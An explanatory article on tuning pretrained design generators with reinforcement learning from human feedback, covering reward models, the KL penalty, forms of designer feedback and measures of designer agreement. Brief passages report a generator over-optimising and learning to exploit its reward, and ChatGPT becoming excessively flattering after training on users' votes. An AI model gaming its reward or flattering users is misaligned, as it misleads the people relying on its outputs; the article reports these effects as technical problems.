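# Tuning pretrained design generators with reinforcement learning from human feedback

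## The method in outline, and what makes design difficult for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generative model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to give each output a numerical score that predicts their choices, and further training shifts the first model towards outputs that score higher. Researchers developed the technique on video games and simulated robots, and it became a standard part of building chat assistants. They now also apply it to models that produce designs, such as app screens, web pages, posters, floor plans, engineering sketches and images.

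### What a pretrained generator reproduces

A generator here is a pretrained model that produces a design from a prompt such as "checkout screen for a small shoe shop". Pretraining fits the model to a very large collection of existing work.

Token-based generators write a design as a sequence of small symbols, called tokens, which may make up the code of a web page, the coordinates of boxes in a layout or the commands of a drawing program. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, draws one, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of a finished page is therefore the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. A diffusion model handles the whole picture at once. Its developers add noise to existing pictures and train the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, guided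 by the prompt. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) names both kinds of model as tools for making visual designs such as user interfaces and slides. The two kinds need different tuning algorithms but can use the same human judgements.

In both families, pretraining favours outputs that resemble the training examples, which vary in quality. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, point out that a model pretrained on internet text imitates the low-quality and buggy code in it along with everything else. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trace the problem to the training objective, which gives the model a reason to put some probability on every example, including poor ones. The objective also doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones. On a web page, for example, it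 treats a button half off the screen and an odd shade of grey alike, as unlikely tokens.

A separate fault is that generated designs look alike. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025), a note for developers who use the company's Claude models, reports that asking for a landing page without further guidance produces the Inter font, a purple gradient on white and hardly any animation. Such safe choices are dominant on the web, so the model samples them most often. The pattern has persisted beyond the 2025 models. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) also found that generated web pages collapse to one look and one structure, and Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, worry that the push for effortless generation makes the problem worse.

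### The recipe in three stages

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a checkout screen on which shoppers struggle to find the total cost. Suppose a generator returns two versions of a checkout screen. Version A puts the total in small grey type between the delivery options and the discount field. Version B puts it in large type above the "Pay" button, but the screen's spacing is a bit uneven.

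The first stage collects judgements. A designer compares two versions of a design and picks the one they prefer. The prompt, the preferred design and the rejected one form a preference pair, and a project gathers hundreds or thousands of these pairs. Projects usually ask for comparisons because people find it hard to give scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people in early trials could not give consistent fine-grained scores.

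The second stage uses these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and one design and returns a single score. Training adjusts the model so that B scores above A, and so that the preferred design scores higher in as many of the other pairs as possible. This usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one design to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Once trained, the reward model can score a checkout screen that no designer has looked at.

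The third stage tunes the generator, now called the policy. The policy produces a batch of new checkout screens, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. After many rounds, totals in small grey type become rare. Throughout, a KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing to a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. Without it, if the reward model always scores a bigger total higher, the policy might come to fill the screen with one enormous number. This is called over-optimisation, and the high score means very little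 because no designer ever judged such a screen.

The cycle can then start again, with designers comparing screens from the tuned generator.

### Origins in games and text

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the approach could work with modern neural networks. Non-experts compared one- to two-second clips of software agents playing Atari games or moving simulated robots. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, which was enough for the agents to learn most of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues had in mind goals that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Design only partly fits that description, because a designer who dislikes a screen can often make a better one.

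Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model and used the KL penalty to keep the tuned model close to the original. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's continuations of a text to the untuned model's 86 to 88% of the time, depending on the target style. Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to a harder task, summarising Reddit posts, with larger models and closely supervised labellers. Their labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate good summaries.

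Chat assistants inherited their version of the method from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first trained the model on written demonstrations, then applied the method to a wide range of instructions, mostly typed by customers. People preferred the outputs of their tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

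Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that people now use the name for several overlapping approaches, some with no reward model. The work of Wu and colleagues, probably the closest design counterpart to these text experiments, is an example of this broader use. It trains a reward model on designers' feedback, but then uses the scores to sort generated pages into preferred and rejected ones and trains the generator on those pairs with ORPO, an algorithm that has neither a reference model nor a KL penalty.

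### What is different about a design

Wu and colleagues argue that a brief for a screen has no single right answer. For example, two designers may agree that shoppers will miss the total on a checkout screen, but one may fix it with colour and the other by moving it to an emptier part of the page. In principle, a score handles this better than imitation does, because both fixes can score well. But comparisons only cover designs the generator already produces, and Wu and colleagues observe that excellent designs are often uncommon. The KL penalty also makes uncommon designs harder to reach, because it penalises departures from the generator's usual output.

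A second complication is that people judge the design as a picture, while the generator writes code or geometry. Wu and colleagues built a pipeline in which a browser loads each generated page, a text-to-image model fills in the missing photographs, and the reward model scores a screenshot against the description. Ordinary gradient calculations cannot pass through the browser, so training cannot directly trace a bad patch of pixels to the line of code responsible. Reinforcement learning can still train the generator because it needs only the score, but that single score applies to the whole page of code, including both good and bad lines. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by using the record of actions on the running page to divide the credit among individual tokens.

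Trained people also disagree about which picture is better. Peng and colleagues had 20 designers judge the same 600 pairs of generated phone screens. On average, two designers chose the same winner 62.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries, their labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time. The designers agreed about 72% of the time on forms, but only 54 to 57% on login, camera and media-player screens. A checkout screen is mostly a form, so it is probably one of the easier cases. It is unclear how experienced the raters were, and seasoned professionals might agree more or less often. *DesignPref* calls the raters professional designers, but *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which appears to use the same judgements, describes a range from students with one introductory course in interface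 design to people whose jobs involve design tasks.

A screenshot also cannot show whether the "Pay" button does anything or whether a discount code changes the total. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, warn that a generated website can compile, pass an automatic check for code errors and still display a blank page. They recorded 24 people using 200 generated websites. The participants wrote 341 comments on usability afterwards, while a model that analysed the 355 screen recordings listed 585 problems. Some of those problems may be spurious, but the difference suggests that people run into more trouble than they write down. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* makes interaction part of the reward. An automated assessor operates each page in a browser, and a judge model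 uses the record to score the page from 0 to 100.

### Cheaper rivals

Much of this is possible without reinforcement learning. Improving the prompt takes almost no effort, and adding "make the total easy to find" would fix version A of the checkout screen. Anthropic's remedy for the purple gradients is a prompt of about 400 tokens that lists fonts and colours to avoid and asks for bolder choices. Anthropic supports it with before-and-after examples but no measurements, and concedes that the model then tends to settle on another font, Space Grotesk. *Mine, Sample, Render* also leaves the generator unchanged. It measured variety across ten pages per prompt and found that its method produced more variety in both appearance and structure than prompting alone for every model tested, though more varied pages aren't necessarily better.

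Ouyang and colleagues compared tuning with prompting directly for text. People preferred their largest tuned model 71% of the time over a GPT-3 of the same size with worked examples in its prompt. That GPT-3 was poor at following instructions, however. Current models are much better at it, so tuning likely has a smaller advantage over a good prompt now, although a prompt still cannot convey a preference that nobody has managed to put into words.

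Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the generator to imitate chosen good examples, is the next most resource-intensive method. Li and colleagues had a coding agent repair generated websites in response to critiques, rewrote the record of how each site was generated so that it led to the repaired version, and trained two generators on the rewritten records. They tested the generators on 184 tasks across 14 new websites, with an automated agent attempting each task. When the critiques came from recordings of people using the sites, task completion rose from 78.8% to 84.8% for one generator and from 83.7% to 90.8% for the other. Other feedback did worse, and the first generator's completion rate fell to 71.7% with critiques based on the code alone and to 75.5% with users' written comments. Human judges also rated the recording-trained versions highest, but the leads were small and the confidence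 intervals overlapped. Li and colleagues did not have the computing power to try RLHF on the same data, so their experiment doesn't show whether a learned reward would have improved the results.

A third alternative, DPO, trains the generator directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proposed the method and described RLHF as complex and often unstable. In the paper's experiments, which were on text, DPO performed as well as RLHF or better.

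Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked why using a reward model should help, given that it cannot contain more information than the comparison pairs it learned from. They proved that under idealised conditions, training through a reward model and training directly on the pairs lead to the same result. But on text summaries, with the same data, starting model and optimiser, training through a reward model did better by 10 to 12 percentage points. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a limited set of comparisons is enough to learn a decent judge but too little to learn a good writer directly. Two further experiments fit this explanation. When the summaries were only two words long, which made writing about as simple as judging, the advantage shrank to roughly one point. It vanished when the score measured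 word overlap with a particular reference summary, because a judge would then have to know that reference summary already.

If they are right, design looks like a promising case. A designer can compare two checkout screens in seconds, while one of Li and colleagues' generators wrote websites averaging 4,329 lines of code. But this extrapolates from text to design, and it assumes a reasonably consistent judge. Swamy and colleagues themselves consider the Bradley–Terry assumption unreasonable when judgements are pooled from many raters, as design data usually are. There are also few preference datasets for graphic design, according to *PosterReward* (2026), which presents a reward model for posters.

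Wu and colleagues started from an existing scorer of screens and trained a reward model on just 181 screens that designers had marked up with sketched annotations. The model then scored about 400,000 generated pages, far more than any group of designers could review. Six members of the research team, judging blind, found that training with these scores improved all three generators they tried. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 1,063 ordinary rankings, almost six times as many items, the one generator they tried did not improve and may have become slightly worse.

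## Collecting feedback: rankings, comments, sketches and revisions

Wu and colleagues collected rankings and marked-up screens from the same designers, who spent equal time on the two tasks. The set with more preference pairs was the less useful one.

### What a designer can tell the model

When a designer ranks the checkout screen with the small grey total below another version, the ranking supplies one bit of information. It doesn't show whether the size of the total, the spacing or the colour determined the choice, so the reward model has to infer the reason from many other pairs. If both versions are bad, the higher-ranked one is only less bad. In that case, Wu and colleagues told their designers to pick the page that would be the better starting point for repairs.

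Rankings are easy to collect, though, and according to *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* they can reveal preferences that people find hard to put into words. A finer answer scale gets a little more information from each comparison. Peng and colleagues offered four answers, from a strong preference for one screen to a strong preference for the other. They also asked raters to ignore placeholder text and missing pictures and focus on the overall design.

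In a written comment such as "the total is hard to find", the designer explains what is wrong with a screen. To turn the comment into a preference pair, a person or a program still has to make a better screen to compare with the original. A sketched annotation is a comment attached to a box or point on the screen, which makes it quicker to write and easier to act on. In a revision, the designer fixes the screen, so the original and edited versions immediately form a pair. Unlike the winner of a ranking, the edited screen can be outside the range of designs the generator already produces.

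### One hour each from 21 designers

Wu and colleagues compared all four forms of feedback with 21 designers at Apple, who had from 2 to more than 30 years of professional experience. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes with each of four feedback interfaces, in random order. Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available code model with 32 billion parameters, generated the screens, writing 32 web pages for each of about 200 descriptions. UIClip, an existing model that scores screenshots of user interfaces, then selected the eight highest-scoring pages for each description so that the designers would not spend time on obviously bad ones.

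Afterwards, six members of the research team looked at a sample of the resulting pairs and chose the better screen in each. They did not know which form of feedback had produced a pair or which screen counted as preferred. The last column of the table gives the share of their 695 choices that matched the designers' feedback.

| Feedback | Items collected | Designer's time per item | Preferred screen in the pair | Agreement |
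|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | about 12 seconds | the page the designer chose | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | about 87 seconds | a language model's repair | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | about 73 seconds | a language model's repair | 63.6% |
| Revisions | 64 | about 207 seconds | the designer's own repair | 76.1% |

For comments, Qwen2.5-Coder received the page's code and the designer's remarks and rewrote the code. Sketches were handled the same way, except that software first found the page element under each box and attached its code to the remark. Wu and colleagues suspect that this helped the model make the repair in the right place. The remarks were also easier to carry out. Plain comments averaged 87 characters and tended to be general, such as a complaint about poor information hierarchy, while remarks attached to boxes averaged 42 characters and tended to ask for something specific,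 such as larger text. For revisions, the researchers converted each page into a design program file that designers could edit without touching code. This was familiar work for the designers, who estimated that revision-like tasks take up a third of their working time and ranking-like tasks 9%.

Wu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each set of pairs. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote 32 pages for each of about 11,600 descriptions, roughly 400,000 in all, and the reward model scored them. The researchers paired the highest-scoring page for each description with a randomly chosen page for the same description, then trained the generator on these new pairs with ORPO.

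The six researchers compared the models by choosing between screenshots from two at a time, again blind. The generator tuned on sketches came first, but its lead over the one tuned on revisions was small and not statistically significant. Both did better than the untuned generator. Tuning on comments or rankings led to no change or a slight drop, also not significant, and rankings came last. Wu and colleagues attribute the success of sketches to volume, since they had almost three times as many sketches as revisions, though the revisions were more reliable.

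The researchers also used the sketch reward model to tune two generators that had not produced any of the annotated screens, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and the newer Qwen3-Coder. Both improved significantly. The judges preferred the tuned Qwen3-Coder's screens to those of OpenAI's GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025 that newer ones have since surpassed. They compared only still images of opening screens, so the result doesn't show which model built the better working page. The untuned Qwen3-Coder also beat the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder of about the same size, so moving to a newer model helped more than the designers' feedback had.

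### Better pairs or just easier ones?

Wu and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of data quality, but it also depends on how much the two screens differ. They drew the ranked pairs at random from the eight pages that UIClip scored highest, so many pairs must have been close in quality. A repaired pair is a page with known flaws and the same page after an attempt to fix them. Even if the designers took equal care with both tasks, the repaired pairs would probably produce higher agreement. The researchers also expected their filter to lower agreement on rankings. The 49.2% figure therefore does not show that designers rank carelessly. With 695 choices spread over four forms, the six-point gap between comments and sketches could be due to chance.

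The same figures show that the repairs often failed. The researchers preferred the original page in about 43% of the comment pairs, 36% of the sketch pairs and 24% of the revision pairs, but training always counted the repaired page as better. A check before training might catch some of these failures. It could use the criteria from *LikeThis! Empowering App Users to Submit UI Improvement Suggestions Instead of Complaints* (2026), which describes a tool that turns app users' complaints into alternative screens. Its evaluators scored separately whether a new screen solved the problem, left the rest of the screen alone and avoided new problems.

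Easy pairs may still be good training material. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, ran a more controlled test on text. They used 32,000 prompts, a small chat model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo to build several sets of preference pairs. For the revised pairs, GPT-4 Turbo lightly edited the small model's answer, and the edited version counted as preferred. For the judged pairs, it chose between two of the small model's own answers. As a control, they also paired the small model's answer with one GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch.

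They trained the small model on each set with several algorithms and tested it on hard questions with known answers. On the June 2024 version of the test, the revised pairs raised accuracy by up to 7.65 percentage points and the judged pairs by up to 4.65, each with its best algorithm. The control pairs lowered accuracy with every preference algorithm, even though their preferred answers came from the same strong model as the revisions. So a big difference in quality within a pair isn't enough to improve accuracy. Revised pairs seem to work because the two versions differ only where the reviser saw a problem, so the model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

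This partly supports Wu and colleagues, because a repaired screen also shares most of its content with the original. However, the advantage in text depended on the algorithm. With DPO, the revised pairs added at most 0.55 points and the judged pairs 4.00. On a second benchmark, where a language model grades the answers, the judged pairs did best. Factual questions also differ greatly from questions of taste in screen design.

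A bigger worry about the Apple result is that the same six researchers checked the pairs and judged the finished generators. If they share a taste, pairs that match it will train a reward model that matches it, which will then tune the generator towards screens they like. Judging blind stops them from deliberately favouring a method, but it doesn't remove this bias. Outside designers, or people who would use the screens, might have ranked the generators differently.

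It's also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the designers' feedback. Every reward model started from UIClip, and tuning Qwen2.5-Coder with UIClip and no designer feedback also improved it. Wu and colleagues did not run this control for the other two generators. The win over GPT-5 may therefore be due in good part to UIClip and less to the 181 sketches.

Finally, the training schedule made little use of the larger number of rankings. Each reward model trained for 100 steps on batches of 32 pairs, and about half of those pairs had labels from UIClip. That left room for around 1,600 pairs from designers, counting repeats. On average, training used each sketch pair about nine times but each ranked pair only once or twice.

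Sketches seem to have been the better choice for a team with less than four hours of designers' time for each form of feedback. More time could change that, because random disagreement in rankings averages out as votes accumulate, as long as the raters share some preference. But collecting more comments won't help if a language model keeps misreading the same kind of comment.

### Using the whole path of a revision

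Wu and colleagues used only the beginning and end of each revision. In an earlier project at Google, Xie, Cheng and colleagues tried to learn from everything in between (*Leveraging Human Revisions for Improving Text-to-Layout Models*, 2024). Their generator, PLay, is a diffusion model that produces layouts for mobile screens. Each layout is a set of boxes with labels such as "button" or "image", each with a position and a size. PLay had learned from nearly 60,000 screens of early Android apps, and its layouts looked dated.

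Four professional designers corrected these layouts in Figma, a design program, while a plugin logged every operation. They had no time limit and took a median of 503 seconds per revision, more than twice the average at Apple. The average revision consisted of 889 logged edits. Xie and colleagues list over 2,000 revision sequences among their contributions, but their experiments use 836 revised layouts, 645 for training and 191 for evaluation.

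Their reward model, called RARE, starts from the idea that a good layout needs little further work. For every tenth logged state of a revision, the researchers calculated the Chamfer distance to the designer's final layout. In its usual form, this measure takes each element in one layout, finds the nearest element in the other, and adds up the gaps in both directions. The reward model learned to predict this distance from the unfinished layout alone, by minimising the average of

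$$\big(r_\theta(z) - d\big)^2$$

where $z$ is a compressed description of the unfinished layout, $r_\theta(z)$ is the model's prediction and $d$ is the actual distance. During tuning, a generated layout earned the negative of its predicted distance. A checkout layout with the total in the wrong corner would score badly, because the model would expect a designer to move it a long way. A preference pair, by contrast, only shows which of two layouts is worse, without any indication of how far off either one is.

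The 645 training examples were too few to train such a model from scratch, so Xie and colleagues first trained it on artificial examples, made by randomly moving, resizing, adding and deleting elements in finished layouts. They then tuned PLay with DDPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for diffusion models, but adjusted only the last ten denoising steps. When they included earlier steps, the generator collapsed towards a narrow range of outputs and learned to exploit the reward.

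The researchers measured success with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which estimates how far a set of generated images is from a reference set, with lower scores meaning closer. Their reference set was revised layouts held out of training. The untuned generator scored 76.6. Tuning with the revision reward lowered the score to 68.8, with an error margin of 0.5, and supervised fine-tuning on the finished revisions lowered it to 68.9, with a margin of 0.6. The difference between the two methods is within error, so on this measure the reward model and reinforcement learning gave no improvement over imitation. Tuning with a reward model trained on preference pairs from the same revisions scored 72.4, which appears worse, but the margin was wider, at 2.6.

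Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning did better than these numbers suggest. They found its layouts more consistent than those from supervised fine-tuning, but they support this with examples and report no blind comparison by human judges. They also cite DocSim, which measures similarity between documents. The generator tuned with the revision reward scored 0.28, and the one tuned with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.26. But the untuned generator scored 0.31 and the designers' own revisions only 0.16, so a higher score can hardly mean a better layout.

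The team also tried a reward that predicted how much more time the designer would spend, and tuning with it gave a FID of 70.1. They attribute this to the designers' varying pace. *Revision Matters* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, suggests another reason. They collected a larger dataset in the same way, with 5,500 revisions for training and 742 for testing, and measured how close the layouts were to the finished designs at each stage. FID was 47.2 at the start and rose to 63.3 a quarter of the way through, before it fell to 37.8, 21.2 and finally 6.5. Designers often put several elements on the page to see how they look and then remove most of them, so a reward based on remaining time would score some layouts higher than earlier ones even though they were further from the finished design.

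A reward based on distance avoids this mistake, but it uses one designer's final layout as the target, so it penalizes another designer's different repair of the same fault.

*Revision Matters* drops the reward on the grounds that a reliable one is hard to define for such long and noisy sequences. Instead, the researchers fine-tuned a small version of Gemini 1.5, a general-purpose model from 2024, to turn an initial layout into the finished one. This brought FID to 24.8, compared with 31.8 for PLay after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Showing Gemini an intermediate state of each revision during training lowered FID to 22.3. Changing the model therefore helped more than adding the intermediate states.

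When the researchers also gave the model several of a designer's intermediate states at test time, FID fell to 10.5, against about 6 for human work. That score overstates the model's ability, because the intermediate states came from the same revisions that led to the reference layouts and so contained part of the answer. The model did not improve its layouts when it revised its own output. By the third round, the version trained with one intermediate state returned its previous layout unchanged 93% of the time. More randomness reduced the copying, but the layouts still did not improve from one round to the next.

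### Choosing judges, screens and signals

Designers are the obvious judges of how a screen looks. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about AI-generated graphic design, relied on graphic designers with 4 to 10 years of experience and a record of client work. Users can help judge whether a screen is easy to use, but their written comments and recorded behaviour can point to different problems. In the website study by Li, Ge and colleagues, the cart and checkout accounted for 20% of users' written comments but only 9% of the problems that a model found in recordings of people using the sites. Search pages accounted for 15% of the comments and 26% of the problems.

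The same study suggests that judging a source of feedback by the repairs it leads to can mislead. A coding agent that only read the source code listed 2,979 problems, several times more than any other source. Repairs based on its list raised task completion from 81% to 86% on one generator's sites and from 94% to 97% on the other's, and no other source did better. Yet human judges gave the lowest ratings to the generators trained on those repairs. The cause is uncertain because the sources differed in how much feedback they supplied. A small trial that includes training the generator is a safer way to choose a source than looking at repaired pages.

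The judges should mostly see the work of the generator the team wants to improve. In the text experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, training on judged pairs of the model's own answers raised accuracy by up to 4.65 points, compared with up to 2.70 for pairs of other models' answers. About 80% of the preferred answers in the second set came from models weaker than the one being trained, which could make it worse. Feedback on another generator's work can still be useful. The sketch reward model helped two generators whose screens the designers had never seen, but these two and the one the designers reviewed all belong to the Qwen family and may well share faults.

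Before judging starts, a filter can remove pages that would waste the judges' time. *TASTE* checked only that each image had generated properly and had a consistent shape. Wu and colleagues filtered more strictly, discarding three out of four pages. This left their designers with subtle choices, but it also meant the feedback included few really bad screens. Because a reward model trained without bad screens may not identify them correctly, the researchers also trained it on pairs from the full range of pages, labelled by UIClip.

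Damaging good pages on purpose also produces clear contrasts. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) does this but warns that artificial defects may not match what people perceive as a problem. The researchers therefore added comparisons by designers, who could operate two undamaged websites side by side. This seems worth the extra time for a checkout, where much depends on what the controls do.

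With a limited budget, researchers also have to choose between covering many pairs and collecting many opinions on each. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, every participant judged every pair, which took 12,000 judgements. Wu and colleagues instead collected few rankings of the same designs, which produces more training pairs but makes it harder to spot pairs that designers disagree on.

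Products that already have users can collect feedback without hiring anyone, but the most common form is poor. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The others almost always asked for complaints, asked for praise much less often, and rarely collected feedback on images. In tests with 13 eBay users, people disagreed about whether a thumbs-up referred to the item on the screen or to the whole feature, and some overlooked thumbs icons placed over a picture. Such votes can also do damage, and Frik and colleagues note that after a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI named a reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one of the causes.

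Choices people make while working are less ambiguous. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a tool in which designers steer an interface generator by picking among variants, and each pick counts as a preference over the variants they didn't pick. By the end of a session, the tool's scoring model ranked the chosen variant above an unchosen one 64.7% of the time when it could use only earlier picks, and 59.6% under a second test protocol. The signal is modest, since chance would be 50%, but collecting it requires no extra effort from the designer.

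Edits are the other by-product worth keeping. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats the edits in a product's logs as a natural source of training data, partly because users may not list all their preferences in a prompt or even be aware of them. But *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinical documents, cautions against assuming that all edits by clinicians are suitable as examples of the right answer. The same probably holds for screens. The generator can learn from a shop owner's edit that moves the total to just above the "Pay" button, but it should probably ignore one that changes the button to the shop's own shade of green.

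## Checking whether designers agree enough to train on

A reward model for general use can only learn preferences that people share, so a team should check how much its designers agree before it trains anything. Their pooled judgements will mix shared preferences with ones specific to a particular product. For example, placing the total just above the "Pay" button would suit most shoppers, but a shop's own shade of green suits few other shops.

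### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of comparisons on which two designers pick the same winner. If they make the same choice on seven of ten pairs of checkout screens, their agreement is 70%. For a larger group, researchers average the agreement across every pair of designers. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the 49.2% agreement for rankings in the Apple study was no better than chance.

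Chance agreement can be much higher than 50%, though. Suppose two designers each flag 10% of screens as seriously faulty, at random. They will agree on 82% of the screens (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without sharing any judgement. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

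In the checkout example, the designers disagree on three pairs and would disagree on about five by chance, so alpha is roughly 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Alpha is 1 when designers agree completely, 0 when they disagree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they disagree more often than that.

Kendall's tau compares whole rankings. Suppose one designer ranks four posters A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. Four posters make six pairs, and the designers order five the same way and one the opposite way, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. For rankings without ties, tau is pairwise agreement on a different scale, so a tau of 0.2 means two people agree on 60% of pairs.

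The fourth measure is whether the majority's preferences form a circle. Suppose three designers rank three posters A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a circle even though each designer's ranking is consistent. No reward model that gives each poster a single score can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A.

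*TASTE* uses tau, cycles and the size of the majority to distinguish three possible explanations for disagreement: the designers are answering at random, they share a weak taste with a lot of individual noise, or they belong to rival camps. The table shows what to expect for each explanation when five people rank four designs per prompt. The last column assumes the most extreme kind of rivalry.

| Measure | Random answers | Weak shared taste | Three designers against two with the reverse ranking |
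|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 50% | above 50% | 40% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0 | above 0 | about −0.2 |
| Kendall's tau | 0 | above 0 | −0.2 |
| Prompts with a cycle | about 21% | below 21% | none |

*TASTE* predicts that rival camps will raise the share of cycles above 21%. This can happen with three or more camps, but with only two, the larger camp wins every vote and no cycle appears. Two completely opposed camps would still be detectable from a negative tau. But real camps would probably agree on basics such as legible text and disagree about, say, dark backgrounds. That could produce a positive tau and few cycles, just as a weak shared taste would. Calculating the agreement between each pair of designers is safer, because camps would show up as groups whose members agree with each other but not with the rest.

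### Twenty designers and one overall choice

The 62.4% agreement that Peng and colleagues measured on phone screens corresponds to an alpha of 0.25, a quarter of the way from chance to complete agreement. When they also counted the strength of the preference, alpha fell to 0.10. One designer gave a strong answer on 0.2% of pairs and another on 94%, so "much better" from one designer may mean no more than "better" from another.

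Thirteen of the 20 designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. GPT-5 grouped the 1,378 explanations by topic. The designers mostly discussed the same aspects of the designs but had different preferences about them. Some found light themes legible and trustworthy, while others thought dark ones looked more premium. They also disagreed about how much information to put on a screen, whether decorative pictures add warmth or distract, and whether one button should dominate.

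These differences seem to be fairly stable. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, a follow-up by the same team, repeatedly split the prompts into two halves and checked whether each person stressed the same considerations in both. The correlation between halves was 0.92 for readability against visual polish and 0.84 for simplicity against completeness, but only 0.53 for light against dark themes. The researchers developed their coding scheme on all the comments, which may have raised these figures somewhat. Participants also kept 92.7% of their choices when they wrote the explanations, but they could see their earlier answers, so this is weak evidence of how often they would have chosen the same screen without seeing them.

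If tastes are stable, a model trained on one designer should predict that designer's choices better than a model trained on everyone. Peng and colleagues tested this with UIClip, the screenshot scorer that Wu and colleagues also started from. They trained a separate version on 360 judgements from each designer and a pooled version on all 7,200. The personal models predicted 60.2% of their designers' remaining choices, compared with 57.5% for the pooled model.

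That gain is small. Each designer's test set had 120 pairs, so a personal model got about three more right. The researchers give no margin of error, and the 20 results are not independent because everyone judged the same pairs. But the pooled model predicted the exact answer on the four-point scale more often, 41.2% of the time against 34.4% for the personal models. GPT-5, which had seen none of the judgements, predicted the winner correctly 57.7% of the time, slightly more often than the pooled model.

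Part of the gap may also come from a weak pooling method. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* predicts a person's choice by finding about 100 visually similar pairs and combining other people's votes on them. For people it had no information about, this method was right 61.1% of the time, more often than the personal models a year earlier. The tests differed slightly, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the earlier pooled model missed a good deal of shared taste.

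Models could probably predict these judgements better than they do now. Strong choices matched the majority 77.7% of the time and weak ones 66.9%. About a quarter of the answers were strong, so around 70% of all choices matched the majority. That is the highest accuracy a model could reach on these judgements if it gave everyone the same answer, and the best pooled result is about nine points below it.

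### Ten designers and nine criteria

*TASTE* splits the overall verdict into separate questions. Two groups of five designers compared images from four generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and FLUX.2, for briefs such as posters, flyers and logos. One group judged how the images looked, answering questions about mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other judged whether the images followed the brief in colour, layout and text. Both groups also gave an overall preference. Each question had its own 80 prompts, and for every prompt a designer compared all six pairs of images.

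The researchers compared the results with existing rankings of sushi, films and photo-style generated images, which they reduced to five people and four items to make the figures comparable. The table converts tau into the share of pairs on which two people agree.

| What people ranked | Mean tau | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Photo-style images from the four best generators | 0.30 | 65% |
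| Designs: is the requested text correct? | 0.22 | 61% |
| Films | 0.22 | 61% |
| Designs: is the layout as requested? | 0.18 | 59% |
| Designs: overall preference | 0.16 | 58% |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 57% |
| Designs: craft of the typography | 0.12 | 56% |
| Designs: colour harmony | 0.10 | 55% |

Designers agree about as much as people do on food and films, and less than people do on photo-style images. Agreement was clearly above chance on all nine criteria. Designers agreed more on typography than on colour harmony, but mainly when asked whether the right words were there. On the choice and spacing of the type, they agreed only very slightly more than on colour harmony. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the prompts differed between questions and the judges differed between the two groups.

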